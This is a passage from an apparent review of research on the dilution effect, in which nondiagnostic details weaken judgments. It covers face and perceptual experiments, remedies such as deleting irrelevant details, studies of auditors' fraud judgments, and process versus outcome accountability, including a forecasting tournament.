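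The researchers blended the top and bottom halves of each face separately, so that a strong top could go with a weak bottom. They had first tested each student on half faces to learn which blends that student found weak, medium and strong. In the faces used for the main comparison, both halves pointed to the same family, so the weaker half was useful, if only slightly. A person who combined the two sensibly should have done at least as well with the whole face as with the stronger half alone.

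The researchers left some of the whole faces normal and shifted one half of the others sideways by 60 pixels. People are used to recognizing faces as wholes, but the researchers expected the shift to make students judge the halves one at a time. Students chose the right family for 91% of the normal faces and 87% of the shifted ones.

To measure dilution, the researchers subtracted each student's accuracy with the stronger half alone from accuracy with the whole face. A negative score means the student did worse with more evidence. The average was +1.4 percentage points for normal faces and −1.9 for shifted ones. Scores were lowest when a strong half was paired with a weak one. For shifted faces of this kind they were reliably below zero, so adding a half that slightly favored the right answer made students more likely to answer wrongly.

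Hotaling and colleagues explain this with a model in which people collect evidence in small steps until they have enough to decide. Suppose a glance at the weak half points to the right family with a probability of 0.55, and a glance at the strong half with a probability of 0.75. Someone whose attention switches evenly between the halves gets a correct step with a probability of (0.55 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.65, which is worse than looking only at the strong half. Someone who takes in the whole face multiplies the odds instead:

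(0.55 / 0.45) × (0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 3.7, or a probability of about 0.79

The model fitted the results best on the assumption that students took in the whole face at about 30% of the steps for normal faces and never for shifted ones. A small change in the layout of a picture seems to have affected whether students averaged, which causes dilution, or multiplied, which does not.

Conversational norms don't easily explain why the scores differed between the two layouts. The researchers told students to treat both halves as parts of a single face, which amounts to telling them to use everything, but they gave this instruction for both layouts. The similarity account does better, since the students were judging resemblance, and a half that looks only vaguely like Jones could make the whole look less like him. But the features were the same in both layouts, so if extra features weaken a resemblance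 simply by being there, they should have done so in the normal faces too.

The effect was small, about 2 percentage points, whereas irrelevant details made unaccountable students' grade predictions about 45% less extreme in the 1989 study. Only 19 people took part, and the researchers chose to test the shifted faces with one strong and one weak half only after seeing the data. The experiment is good evidence that dilution can occur without words or a speaker, but it doesn't show that the same process produces most of the dilution in judgments of people.

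### Overrating the useful evidence

Tasks using beads or faces have correct answers, but most tasks in dilution research do not. Researchers therefore usually compare two groups' judgments and assume that the irrelevant details caused any error. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) questioned this assumption in *A dilution effect without dilution*. They ran five experiments using a task with objectively correct answers, so they could check each judgment separately.

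Participants showed the usual dilution effect, judging a piece of diagnostic evidence to be stronger when it appeared alone than when a nondiagnostic piece accompanied it. But they judged the two pieces together fairly accurately. Their main error was to overestimate the diagnostic evidence when it appeared alone.

An invented example shows why an ordinary dilution experiment would miss this. Suppose the evidence really supports a conclusion by 4 to 1, and the irrelevant addition changes nothing. Here are two ways in which people might misjudge it:

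| | Useful evidence alone | Irrelevant evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| People misled by the addition | 4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| People who overrate the useful evidence | 6 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

In both cases the judged odds fall by about a third when the irrelevant evidence is added. In the second case, this brings people to the correct answer, 4 to 1. A researcher who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell the two cases apart, and would probably blame the irrelevant evidence for an error both times.

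Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people who see only one piece of evidence make a biased guess about the missing piece. For example, someone looking at evidence worth 4 to 1 might assume that the hidden piece probably points in the same direction, and treat it as worth another 1.5. The judged odds are then 4 × 1.5 = 6. If the hidden piece proves neutral, the person replaces the imagined 1.5 with a 1, and the odds fall to 4. Of the explanations the researchers compared, this one fitted their results best.

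The mistake is to count the hidden piece of evidence before seeing it. The missing evidence may well be more likely to agree with the visible evidence than to contradict it, but an estimate based on the visible evidence should already account for that. The estimates a person could reach after looking have to average out to the present one, so someone who expects to become more confident on average should already be more confident.

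*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, a shorter account of research with the same result, describes the materials as simple perceptual stimuli. Participants estimated likelihood ratios, and the effect appeared within the same person's judgments. This makes a conversational explanation of the overrating less likely. In a grade experiment, people who learn only the study hours might infer that the experimenter thought the hours were enough. People who repeatedly see sometimes one piece of evidence and sometimes two have less reason to infer anything from what the experimenter leaves out.

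In Shanteau's bead task, by contrast, participants were already too cautious after two white beads, at 69.3% instead of 84%, and the uninformative beads moved them further from the right answer. Dilution therefore seems to describe at least two kinds of mistake, even in tasks where nobody is trying to communicate anything, and the size of the gap doesn't show which one people are making.

### Consequences for the two accounts

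The conversational and accountability accounts are both meant to explain why people give weight to irrelevant details. If people judge the mixture of relevant and irrelevant details correctly, there is no such effect to explain. This seems to be a bigger problem for the conversational account, because people who looked for meaning in every detail should have made errors when they saw the irrelevant one.

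The similarity account can be adapted. A student who studies 3 hours a week closely matches the picture of a failing student, so people who predict by resemblance may expect worse grades than 3 hours of study implies. Filling in missing details could also make predictions too extreme. Someone who knows only that Robert studies 31 hours a week may imagine a young man who is always in the library and never sees anyone. Learning that he plays tennis and goes on dates makes him seem more ordinary, and the prediction becomes more moderate. Resemblance would still explain why predictions differ with and without the irrelevant details, but the account would have to drop its original claim that those details lead people astray.

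Overrating the study time could account for much of the dilution among participants in the 1989 experiment who were not held accountable. If the grade predictions made with the added details (an extremity of 0.315) were correct, people who saw only the study time (0.575) overrated it by a factor of about 1.8. That error would be large but not absurd, and nobody knows what the correct prediction for Robert was.

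This explanation accounts much less well for why accountability increased dilution. Accountable participants went from 0.62 with study time alone to 0.11 with the irrelevant details added, so for 0.11 to be right, they must have overrated study time more than fivefold when they saw it alone. Accountable and unaccountable people also made nearly the same predictions from study time alone, but differed when they had read the irrelevant details. The correct prediction from a given description cannot depend on whether the reader expects an interview, so the unaccountable group's 0.315 and the accountable group's 0.11 cannot both be accurate, and at least one group misjudged the mixed evidence. Filling in a gap is a poor explanation for this difference because people do it when the details are absent, and accountability changed how they handled details they had read.

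There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to written descriptions. The second half of a picture fills an obvious gap, whereas a sentence about a student's plants, added to one about how many hours he works, doesn't fill an obvious gap or replace anything in particular. If filling in matters for text, dilution should be strongest when a detail contradicts what readers would otherwise have assumed. For example, learning that a supposed recluse plays tennis might dilute a prediction about him, while learning the color of his front door would not.

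People sometimes react differently to the same words when they learn something new about where the words came from, as the students in Schwarz and colleagues' study did. Neither averaging nor filling in explains this. A picture of half a face leaves little room for inferences based on its source, so experiments with images may miss a cause that matters for text.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by using real students whose grades they know. They could calculate how well study time predicts grades, with and without a given hobby. Some participants would see only the study time, and others would see the hobby too. In each group, the researchers would tell some participants that a tutor had chosen the facts and others that a computer had picked them at random. If participants overrated study time when they saw it alone, regardless of how it was chosen, that would support the missing-evidence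 explanation. If they were accurate about study time alone but too cautious when told that a tutor, rather than a computer, had added the hobby, the conversational account would have the kind of support it currently lacks.

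## Asking people to sort, rate or remove irrelevant details

The conversational and similarity accounts also disagree about how to prevent dilution. On the conversational account, people use the fact that a student keeps plants because they assume it is relevant. If they consider whether keeping plants has anything to do with grades, they should realize it doesn't and ignore it. Asking people to separate the useful details from the useless ones should therefore lead them to make roughly the same predictions as if they knew only the student's study time.

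On the similarity account, recognizing that a detail is useless doesn't help much, because the detail remains part of people's picture of the student. To illustrate with Tversky's formula and invented numbers, suppose the features a student shares with the typical failing student are worth 6, the features only he has (his tennis and his plants) are worth 4, and the unshared features count half as much as the shared ones. Leaving aside the features that only the typical failing student has, his similarity is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. Labeling his tennis and his plants "useless for predicting grades" leaves his similarity at 4, because he still has those features. If people remove both details from the description and judge only what is left, it rises to 6.

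### Sorting against deleting

Kemmelmeier compared these strategies in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, which reports three experiments with a total of 259 participants. Explicitly telling participants to distinguish diagnostic from nondiagnostic information did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the nondiagnostic items before making a judgment, which he calls perceptual control. In his view, these results fit a perceptual explanation and are inconsistent with a conversational one.

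The experiments on sorting instructions averaged about 86 people each, so they could easily have missed a useful reduction in dilution. Even if an experiment of that size had only four equal groups (with and without details, with and without the instruction), its estimate of the reduction would have a margin of error of about 0.85 standard deviations. But the instructions' apparent failure agrees with Meyvis and Janiszewski's finding that product information weakened people's beliefs even after they had acknowledged that it was irrelevant.

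The success of deletion is informative because people who cross out the tennis and the plants have still read those details and know that the experimenter chose to include them. If that knowledge were enough to cause dilution, crossing out the details should not undo it, even though the description that remains is the same as the one given to people who never saw them.

### Rating the details first, alone or in a group

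In *Small Group Predictions on an Uncertain Outcome*, Young, Price and Claybrook (2001) found that nondiagnostic information influenced the predictions of small groups in the same way as those of individuals. Groups might be expected to do better, since only one member needs to point out that a detail is irrelevant. The researchers also let participants rate how diagnostic each item was before making a prediction, but this procedure did not reduce dilution as intended.

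The conversational account can explain the group result more easily than the ratings result. Group members can question one another, but none of them knows why the experimenter mentioned the plants, so discussion may only produce more theories. They may also feel obliged to discuss every item on the sheet. Rating, however, makes each person consider directly whether an item is useful, and pretest raters in other studies dismissed such items when asked that same question.

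Asking people to rate how useful the plants are for predicting grades suggests that the plants might be of some use, and it makes people spend time on an item they could have skipped. The ratings could therefore have both removed some dilution and added some back.

### Dismissing a detail and using it anyway

Two studies of auditors compared people's opinions of the details with their judgments. In the first experiment in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017), accounting students, most of them also practicing auditors, saw three warning signs about a company, such as accounting staff who tried to limit the auditors' access to information, and estimated how likely it was that management was committing fraud. They then read three more facts, which the researchers had chosen as nondiagnostic, and gave a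 new estimate. They were asked whether each fact pointed to possible fraud only after they had given both estimates.

Sixty-three participants classified every item as the researchers had intended. Yet they had lowered their estimates by an average of 10 percentage points after reading facts that they themselves said did not point to fraud.

Part of that drop was probably sensible, because some of the added facts were favorable, such as that management investigated departures from the company's controls. A fact that doesn't point to fraud can still be evidence against it, and participants who read favorable facts lowered their estimates by 18 points. The neutral facts, such as that the company had centralized its accounting, are a fairer test. The 23 people who read those and classified everything correctly lowered their estimates by 9.5 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 18).

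In a second experiment, Eilifsen and colleagues used facts less related to fraud, such as a change of advertising agency or a fall in the company's property taxes. Estimates rose by only about 1 point on average. These participants also gave two estimates of much the same case, so it is less likely that the earlier drop came only from second thoughts. The result also resembles Fein and Hilton's finding that clearly irrelevant details dilute judgments less than pseudorelevant ones.

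Of the 110 people in the main analysis, only 23 rated all three of these remoter facts as irrelevant to fraud. The other 87 thought at least one was relevant, yet the group's estimates barely changed. In the first experiment, by contrast, people dismissed the added facts as irrelevant but changed their estimates anyway. The two experiments used different people and materials, but together they suggest that what someone says about a detail's relevance is a poor guide to its influence. This weakens the case for any remedy that relies on getting people to state an opinion about each item. The second experiment's results are also hard for both accounts to explain, because most people found some relevance in the added facts without diluting their estimates, and an expired patent should make a company look less like a typical fraud.

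The other study, Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, tested telling people what to look for. In it, 140 senior auditors from large firms read about a textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9. About half filled in a checklist as they read, marking 19 recognized risk factors as present or absent. For some auditors, the case also included irrelevant facts, such as that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays.

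According to the conversational account, a checklist of this kind should make the holidays easier to ignore because it spells out what matters. Instead, irrelevant facts lowered the ratings given by auditors with the checklist by 0.63 points and raised those given by auditors without it by 0.15. When asked later, the auditors rated the irrelevant facts as having almost no bearing on fraud. Wood's explanation is that auditors judge how similar a company is to a fraudulent one. The checklist in effect describes a fraudulent company, which encourages auditors to count anything not in the description as a mismatch.

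The evidence is thin. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. In the high-risk version of the case, auditors who read the irrelevant facts gave nearly the same rating with the checklist (6.50) as without it (6.60). The two groups differed mainly when they read only relevant facts (7.00 with the checklist, 6.07 without). The checklist may therefore have made the real warning signs look stronger, much as Sanborn and colleagues' participants overrated useful evidence when they saw it on its own. In the low-risk version, by contrast, the two groups gave almost equal ratings after reading only relevant facts, and the checklist group gave lower ratings after reading the irrelevant ones.

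### Permission to ignore

A defender of the conversational account can reply that sorting measures only participants' own opinions of the items. As Eilifsen and colleagues describe the account, participants may use an item they consider worthless because they infer that the experimenter considers it relevant. Participants don't learn from sorting the items that the experimenter broke a rule of conversation by including that one.

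Asking people to cross out the useless items and judge from the rest might then give them permission to ignore those items. By asking, the experimenter accepts that some items are useless and implies that the rest are enough. That could restore people's trust in the study hours. If people only decide that the plants are meaningless, they might still wonder why the experimenter mentioned them.

Mercier suggests that people use irrelevant items because they find it hard to justify ignoring them. This also implies that people should find it easier to discard an irrelevant line when asked to delete it, because the request is justification enough.

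One weakness of this reply is that asking people to sort items into useful and useless also implies that some are useless. That hint is at least as strong as the general warning in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* that some information might be irrelevant, after which dilution disappeared. If the warning was enough to suspend the presumption of relevance, the sorting request should be too. A defender would have to explain why people took the hint from the warning but not from the sorting request. Perhaps a warning lets people skip whatever looks useless, while sorting makes them dwell on it. But Kemmelmeier's reanalysis casts doubt on the warning's effect, so there may be no difference to explain.

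An experiment could separate the effect of permission to ignore useless items from the effect of removing them from view. Some participants would mark the useless items and be told they may ignore them, while every item stayed visible. For others, a computer would hide the same items, with a note that they may matter but there is no room to display them. If dilution depends on permission, it should vanish in the first group and persist in the second. If the similarity account is right, the results should be reversed.

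The similarity account also has the odd implication that deleting a useless detail can make people's predictions milder, which nobody seems to have tested. Peters and Rothbart concluded that a useless detail can strengthen a prediction if it is typical of the category. Suppose people read that an idle student also sleeps until noon, and regard this as useless for predicting grades but typical of failing students. Deleting it should make their predictions milder. There is no obvious reason for that to happen if deletion works only by giving people permission to ignore the experimenter's padding.

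### How the remedies compare

The remedies differ in who has to identify the useless items and in whether those items stay in view:

| Remedy | Who picks out the useless items | Items still in view? | Effect on dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Nobody, unless the reader chooses to | Yes | Disappeared in one experiment, though the interpretation is in dispute |
| Sorting or rating | The person judging | Yes | No reduction found |
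| Deletion | The person judging | No | Disappeared |

Asking people to remove irrelevant details has produced the best result, but only in one small set of experiments. Asking them to rate the details has the most evidence against it, from both individuals and groups. A warning is the easiest to give and might help, though the vaguer one in the 1989 experiment did not prevent heavy dilution.

Eilifsen and colleagues instead tested changing the question. Some participants estimated the probability that one company was fraudulent, and others estimated how many of 100 such companies were. Adding favorable facts lowered the average answer from 70% to 44% for one company, and from 26 to 17 for 100 companies. The second drop is much smaller in points, but both estimates fell by about a third. Asking about 100 companies clearly lowered the initial estimate. It is less clear that it helped people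 disregard the added facts, although the one-company group did move further when the answers are converted to odds.

Unlike a warning or a rating, deletion can also permanently remove relevant details that people have misjudged. In the first experiment by Eilifsen and colleagues, 58 of the 174 people who completed the questionnaire classified at least one of the three real warning signs as not pointing to fraud, although seven experienced audit managers had unanimously said that all three did. If all 174 had deleted whatever they considered useless, a third of them would have discarded relevant evidence.

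The managers didn't always agree with one another either, and were unanimous on only 9 of the 41 facts they reviewed. Four of the seven thought that management's attempt to justify improper accounting pointed to fraud, yet the researchers went on to use that fact as nondiagnostic. Crossing out a student's plants is easy because almost everyone agrees that they're irrelevant. But someone reviewing a company's accounts or a long answer from an AI system has to decide about many details on which competent people disagree.

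A safer version would be to set the doubtful items aside, make a judgment from the rest, and then bring the items back one at a time, giving a reason for any change each one causes. This keeps useless details out of the first judgment without permanently discarding a warning sign. But bringing the items back might also bring back some of the dilution, since the participants in 1989 who expected to explain themselves easily found reasons why tennis mattered.

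## Auditors, and accountability for procedure or outcome

The students in the 1989 experiment had no training in predicting grades, and few had probably ever had to defend such a prediction. Auditors, who check whether a company's accounts fairly represent its finances, are trained to weigh evidence, and their superiors routinely review their conclusions. If expecting questions made auditors dilute twice as much, audit firms would have a serious problem, because they can hardly stop reviewing their staff's work.

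Auditors also see a lot of irrelevant material. Hoffman and Patton (1997) observed in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments* that auditors often gather information for several tasks from a single source. A fact that matters for valuing a company's inventory can therefore turn up next to a sign of fraud. Such facts resemble Fein and Hilton's pseudorelevant details, which diluted judgments more than plainly irrelevant ones did.

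Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that conversational norms can explain dilution among auditors, because auditors have to separate relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. This argument works better for real audits than for experiments. In an experiment, a researcher writes the case and asks a question about it, so an auditor has much the same reason as a student to wonder why the case mentions the company's holidays.

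### Dilution among auditors

Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, was the first to show the dilution effect in auditors. The participants were fairly junior, averaging no more than three and a half years' experience. They read a case about an invented company. The case described an event that either raised or lowered the company's exposure to fraud, and included work papers from later in the year that had no bearing on fraud. The auditors estimated how much the company's exposure had changed. In a separate task, they rated ten such events without any work papers. Hackenbrack put the two sets of ratings on one scale and found that auditors estimated a smaller change when they had read the work papers.

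Some of the work papers reflected well on the company, some reflected badly on it, and others did neither. When the event had raised the risk of fraud, the favorable and unfavorable papers both diluted estimates more than the neutral ones did. So bad news unrelated to fraud made auditors less suspicious than the event alone would have. This makes more sense if auditors averaged the evidence than if they diluted only because they took good news as a sign of honest management. The average of a mild worry and a serious one is lower than the serious one alone. When the event had lowered the risk of fraud, the kind of work paper made no difference.

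Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, asked 149 auditors and other accounting professionals to judge the risk that a company had misstated how much its customers owed it. Irrelevant information lowered their estimates for high-risk companies and raised them for low-risk ones, so they weren't simply becoming more trusting as they read more. Perry also gave some participants excerpts from official auditing standards to remind them what to look for, but the excerpts did not consistently reduce dilution.

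Experience may give auditors some protection against irrelevant information. Shelton (1999), in *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, compared audit seniors, who have a few years' experience, with the managers and partners above them. Each auditor read one case and judged whether the company could stay in business. Irrelevant information diluted the seniors' judgments but did not significantly change those of managers and partners. However, auditors are not assigned to ranks at random, and firms presumably promote people partly for their good judgment, so the result could reflect who stays in the profession as much as what they learn there.

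Giordano (2023), in *The Effect of Nondiagnostic Information on Internal Auditor Skepticism*, found no such protection among internal auditors, who work for the organization they examine. The auditors read relevant information about a company's financial controls, in some cases after an irrelevant description of its chief information officer. Those who read that the officer was gregarious judged problems less likely than those who read that the officer was introverted or read no description. Neither experience nor professional certification changed the strength of the effect.

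This fits the similarity account well. Giordano chose the gregarious description because it contradicts the stereotype of a technology executive, whereas the introverted one matches it. The researcher mentioned the officer's personality in both cases, so auditors who presumed it was relevant should have had a reason to use either description. They might have found friendliness easier to interpret, for example as a sign of openness, but Giordano took account of how warm and how relevant they thought the description was.

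All of these auditors were judging invented companies or an invented executive. Waller and Zimbelman (2003), in *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, tried to extend the finding to the field by looking for dilution in existing records. Such evidence is useful in the dispute over conversational norms because no experimenter selects the facts in an archive for participants to interpret. But the irrelevant facts aren't randomly assigned. A thick file may belong to a large client whose risk really is closer to average, so moderate judgments in thick files need not be mistakes. Archival data also can't show whether accountability makes dilution worse unless some of the auditors were less accountable than others.

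### Expecting to defend an estimate of fraud

Hackenbrack mentioned accountability only in closing remarks. Hoffman and Patton tested its effect on similarly junior auditors. They told some of the auditors that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors, and promised the others anonymity. All the participants then estimated the likelihood of fraud in six cases. Each case contained two strong warning signs, and some also contained other evidence, including irrelevant facts favorable or unfavorable to the client.

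Irrelevant facts lowered the estimates of both groups, and accountable auditors did not dilute more than anonymous ones. Accountable auditors gave higher estimates of fraud overall. Higher estimates can offset dilution without reducing the effect of the irrelevant facts, so Perry is only partly right to describe accountability in this experiment as working against the dilution effect. Suppose anonymous auditors put the likelihood of fraud at 70% from the warning signs alone and at 60% when they also read irrelevant facts. If accountability adds 5 points to every estimate, the figures become 75% and 65%. The 65% is closer to the undiluted 70% than the 60% was, but the irrelevant facts still lower the estimate by 10 points.

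Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, expected accountability to increase dilution and time pressure to reduce it. Auditors first judged the risk of misstatement in eight short cases that contained only diagnostic information. They then judged a long case, which repeated the diagnostic information from one of the short cases and added irrelevant material. Dilution was measured as the difference between an auditor's judgments of the long case and the matching short case.

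As Glover predicted, auditors under time pressure showed a smaller dilution effect, though it did not disappear. Accountability made no significant difference, with or without time pressure. Glover suggested that auditors who are short of time filter out the less important material and concentrate on what matters.

Simple filtering is a more likely explanation for the effect of time pressure than the idea that a deadline gives people the excuse Mercier thought they need to ignore irrelevant items. If a deadline worked as an excuse, it should have reduced dilution more among auditors who expected to explain themselves than among other auditors, but Glover found no significant sign of this.

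Favere-Marchesi and Pincus got a different result in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006). They replicated dilution in a sample of internal auditors and found that accountability affected both how often auditors diluted and by how much. An average alone doesn't separate these two measures, since a drop of 10 points could mean that everyone lowered their estimates by 10 points, or that half of them lowered theirs by 20 and the rest ignored the irrelevant facts. They also varied how high up the organization the auditors would report, but this had no significant effect.

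The abstract of the 2006 study reports an effect of accountability without stating its direction. In a later dissertation on auditors' use of expert systems, Lombardi writes that accountability to superiors makes dilution among auditors worse. That overstates the research, since neither Hoffman and Patton nor Glover found an increase when they looked for one. Their results don't rule out a modest increase, though. Even the 1989 experiment was compatible with anything from a barely noticeable increase to a very large one, and a study could easily miss an effect at the lower end.

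### Why auditors might not react as students did

Auditors may feel accountable all the time. If years of reviews have taught them to account for everything in a file, a promise of anonymity might not break the habit, and the anonymous and accountable groups in an experiment would think in much the same way. Some evidence counts against this. Hoffman and Patton's auditors gave higher fraud estimates when they expected to face a panel, so they must have noticed the difference. Bagley (2007) found that auditors became more apprehensive about being evaluated as they answered to more parties, so evidently they could still feel more accountable. However, Bagley could not show that the extra apprehension changed how well they performed a complex task. Auditors might therefore worry more about a review without reading the file any differently.

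Auditors might also know what reviewers want. The students in 1989 could not tell which answer the interviewer would prefer, but an auditor who may face a panel of experienced colleagues can guess that they would prefer a false alarm to a missed fraud. As Wood points out, underestimating the risk of fraud can contribute to a firm approving fraudulent accounts, which exposes it to lawsuits and large losses. An accountable auditor can therefore be cautious by giving a higher estimate of the risk, without thinking about the case in a more complex way.

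That is consistent with the higher estimates, and with Tetlock's view that people conform to an audience whose opinion they know. Lombardi also reports that less experienced auditors tend to match their judgments to a partner's view when they know it. A better test would make auditors accountable to a reviewer whose preferences they couldn't guess. If they then diluted more, the auditors' knowledge of what reviewers want would be a good explanation for the earlier results.

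Wariness about fraud could also have hidden an increase in dilution, but only if it raised estimates more in cases with irrelevant facts than in cases without them. Adding the same number of points to every estimate leaves dilution unchanged, as in the example above. Suppose that harder thinking about the irrelevant facts lowers the 60% estimate to 52%, and that wariness then adds 13 points to this estimate but only 5 to the 70% estimate. The final estimates are again 75% and 65%, which hides the extra 8 points of dilution. Wariness could have this uneven effect if strong warning signs alone already bring auditors close to the highest estimate they are willing to give.

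Glover's experiment makes this less plausible, because it measured dilution from both high and low risks. When a company looks safe, irrelevant facts raise the risk estimate toward the middle, and wariness raises it further. If wariness hid extra dilution in the high-risk cases, it should have exaggerated dilution in the low-risk ones. Any real increase should therefore have shown up when the two were combined, but Glover found no significant effect.

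The design of the experiments may be a simpler reason. In 1989, each student read only one description of Robert and had nothing to compare it with. Hoffman and Patton's auditors saw two strong warning signs in all six cases, and Glover's auditors had already judged the same diagnostic facts in a short case. People who expect to defend their answers have a reason to keep them consistent, since a reviewer could ask why they answered 70% in one case and 60% in another when the warning signs were the same. Accountability could therefore have made auditors think more about the irrelevant facts but also made them more reluctant to let those facts change their answers. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving each auditor only one case, as Shelton did, and telling half of the auditors to expect a review.

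### Answering for the method or the result

Process accountability means having to answer for how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability for how accurate the judgment was. The 1989 experiment used process accountability, because the interview was about the information people use and not whether they had Robert's grades right.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for procedure with accountability for outcomes in three experiments published in 1996. People who had to answer for their procedure used more of the available information. Whether this helped depended on how relevant the information was. Outcome accountability only made judgments worse. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that it puts people under pressure but gives them no guidance on how to respond. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) quotes a passage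 in which they compare it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

A weighted average shows how using more information can help with one task and hurt with another. Suppose someone predicting Robert's grades gives his study hours a weight of 4 and each of four irrelevant details a weight of 0.5, and treats each detail as a sign of average grades. The details have a total weight of 2, so the prediction is 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%, as far from average as it would be if based on study hours alone. If process accountability doubled every weight, the figure would still be 8 / (8 + 4), or 67%. But people have usually noticed the study hours already, so extra effort is likely to go to details they would otherwise have skimmed. If only the weights of the irrelevant details double, the figure falls to 4 / (4 + 4), or 50%.

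Now suppose the four neglected items are useful, such as Robert's marks on four earlier tests. Giving them more weight would make the prediction more accurate. In both cases, the person making the prediction has stopped neglecting part of the description. This could be why accountability stopped people from neglecting later evidence in Tetlock's 1983 study but increased dilution in the 1989 study.

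The advantage of process accountability in the 1996 experiments does not hold generally. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe evidence that pressure to justify a procedure can make people more susceptible to the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more attractive. As in dilution, something worthless changes a judgment. They also cite a 2011 study by de Langhe and colleagues in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that called for more holistic judgment.

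Patil and colleagues note that the two kinds of accountability have often differed in other ways. Participants who answer for their process usually expect an interview, which may suggest that the researchers value their opinions. Those who answer for outcomes often have no interview, and in several experiments they just earned a bonus for accurate answers. Small changes in wording may matter too, since "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds friendlier than a demand to justify one's views. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability could come from treating participants with more respect.

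The researchers also worry that laboratory participants rarely know what counts as a good procedure. Without a standard to follow, participants look for a judgment they could defend to almost anyone, so they consider it from several sides. Organizations usually have official procedures, and employees can satisfy a reviewer by following them, even when the procedures are bad. That might apply to auditors, whose firms give them standards and checklists. It would also mean that the 1989 experiment is a poor guide to reviews in which people know exactly what the reviewer will check.

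### The forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues studied accountability over a much longer period, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications, and could update their forecasts until each question closed. All of them first received forecasting training, which included advice such as checking how often similar events had happened.

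The researchers randomly assigned about 600 people to each of three arrangements:

- Outcome accountability: only accuracy counted, and forecasters could use whatever method they liked.
- Process accountability: only the quality of the forecasting process counted. Half of the score came from other forecasters, who rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the training. The other half came from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their justifications.
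- Hybrid accountability: accuracy and process counted equally.

The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives a 75% probability to an event that then occurs, and therefore 25% to its not occurring, the score is:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each arrangement and scored the averages. They also recorded how often other forecasters changed their own predictions after reading a justification:

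| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a question with two possible answers, someone who always gave the correct answer a 63% probability would score about 0.277, while someone who always gave it 59% would score about 0.330. The difference is modest, but it was statistically significant and grew during the tournament. Similarly, individual forecasters held accountable for process were about as accurate as those held accountable for outcomes on the early questions, but less accurate on later ones. Individuals under the hybrid arrangement were about as accurate as the outcome group throughout.

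The growing gap helps to explain why Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found outcome accountability harmful and Chang and colleagues found it helpful. People held accountable for outcomes aren't told which information to use, but they can learn this with enough feedback. In a single laboratory session, they have little chance to discover which of their methods work. Forecasters who answered for outcomes received a new accuracy score about three times a month and could change their approach if it was failing.

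Process-accountable forecasters wrote the most persuasive justifications. When readers changed their predictions, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, but their accuracy improved by about as much whichever group had written the justification. Having to impress readers seems to have taught forecasters to explain themselves well, which is useful in an organization, but it did not make their own predictions more accurate than the other groups'.

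The way the researchers scored process may have contributed to this. In earlier years, forecasters who updated often and cited many sources had been more accurate, so the researchers rewarded these activities. But those forecasters may have been active because they were curious or conscientious, and rewarding activity doesn't give other people those qualities. Similarly, in all three groups, forecasters who reported using the training guidelines were more accurate, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. The forecasters did not know exactly which activities earned points, so they could not easily have inflated their scores on purpose. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a different process score might have led to a different result.

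They also report that a separate group with no accountability did much worse than outcome-accountable forecasters on the same platform (0.411 against 0.282). This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not consider the two groups well matched, and only the accountable forecasters in this comparison had been trained. Training may not explain the difference, since untrained outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.269, about the same as trained ones.

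The tournament shows that rewarding people for a diligent, well-explained process can leave them less accurate than rewarding accuracy itself, at least when they get regular feedback and the questions have clear answers. But it didn't compare answers to questions with and without irrelevant facts, so it wasn't a test of dilution and can't show that the process group did worse because it used too much information.

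### When more effort helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research up to the late 1990s and tried to identify when accountability makes people more self-critical. They concluded that people should learn about it before they form an opinion, and that the audience should have several characteristics:

- Its views are unknown.
- It is interested in accuracy.
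- It cares about how people reach their judgments, and not only about the result.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed to a view tend to defend it. In his interview with Beck, Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

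These conditions make careful thought more likely, but careful thought doesn't correct every error. It helps when people have overlooked something they could catch by paying more attention to the evidence. It does little for someone who needs a rule they have never learned, such as how to combine probabilities. It can also make matters worse when the error comes from using information that people should ignore but that isn't obviously irrelevant. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, say that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

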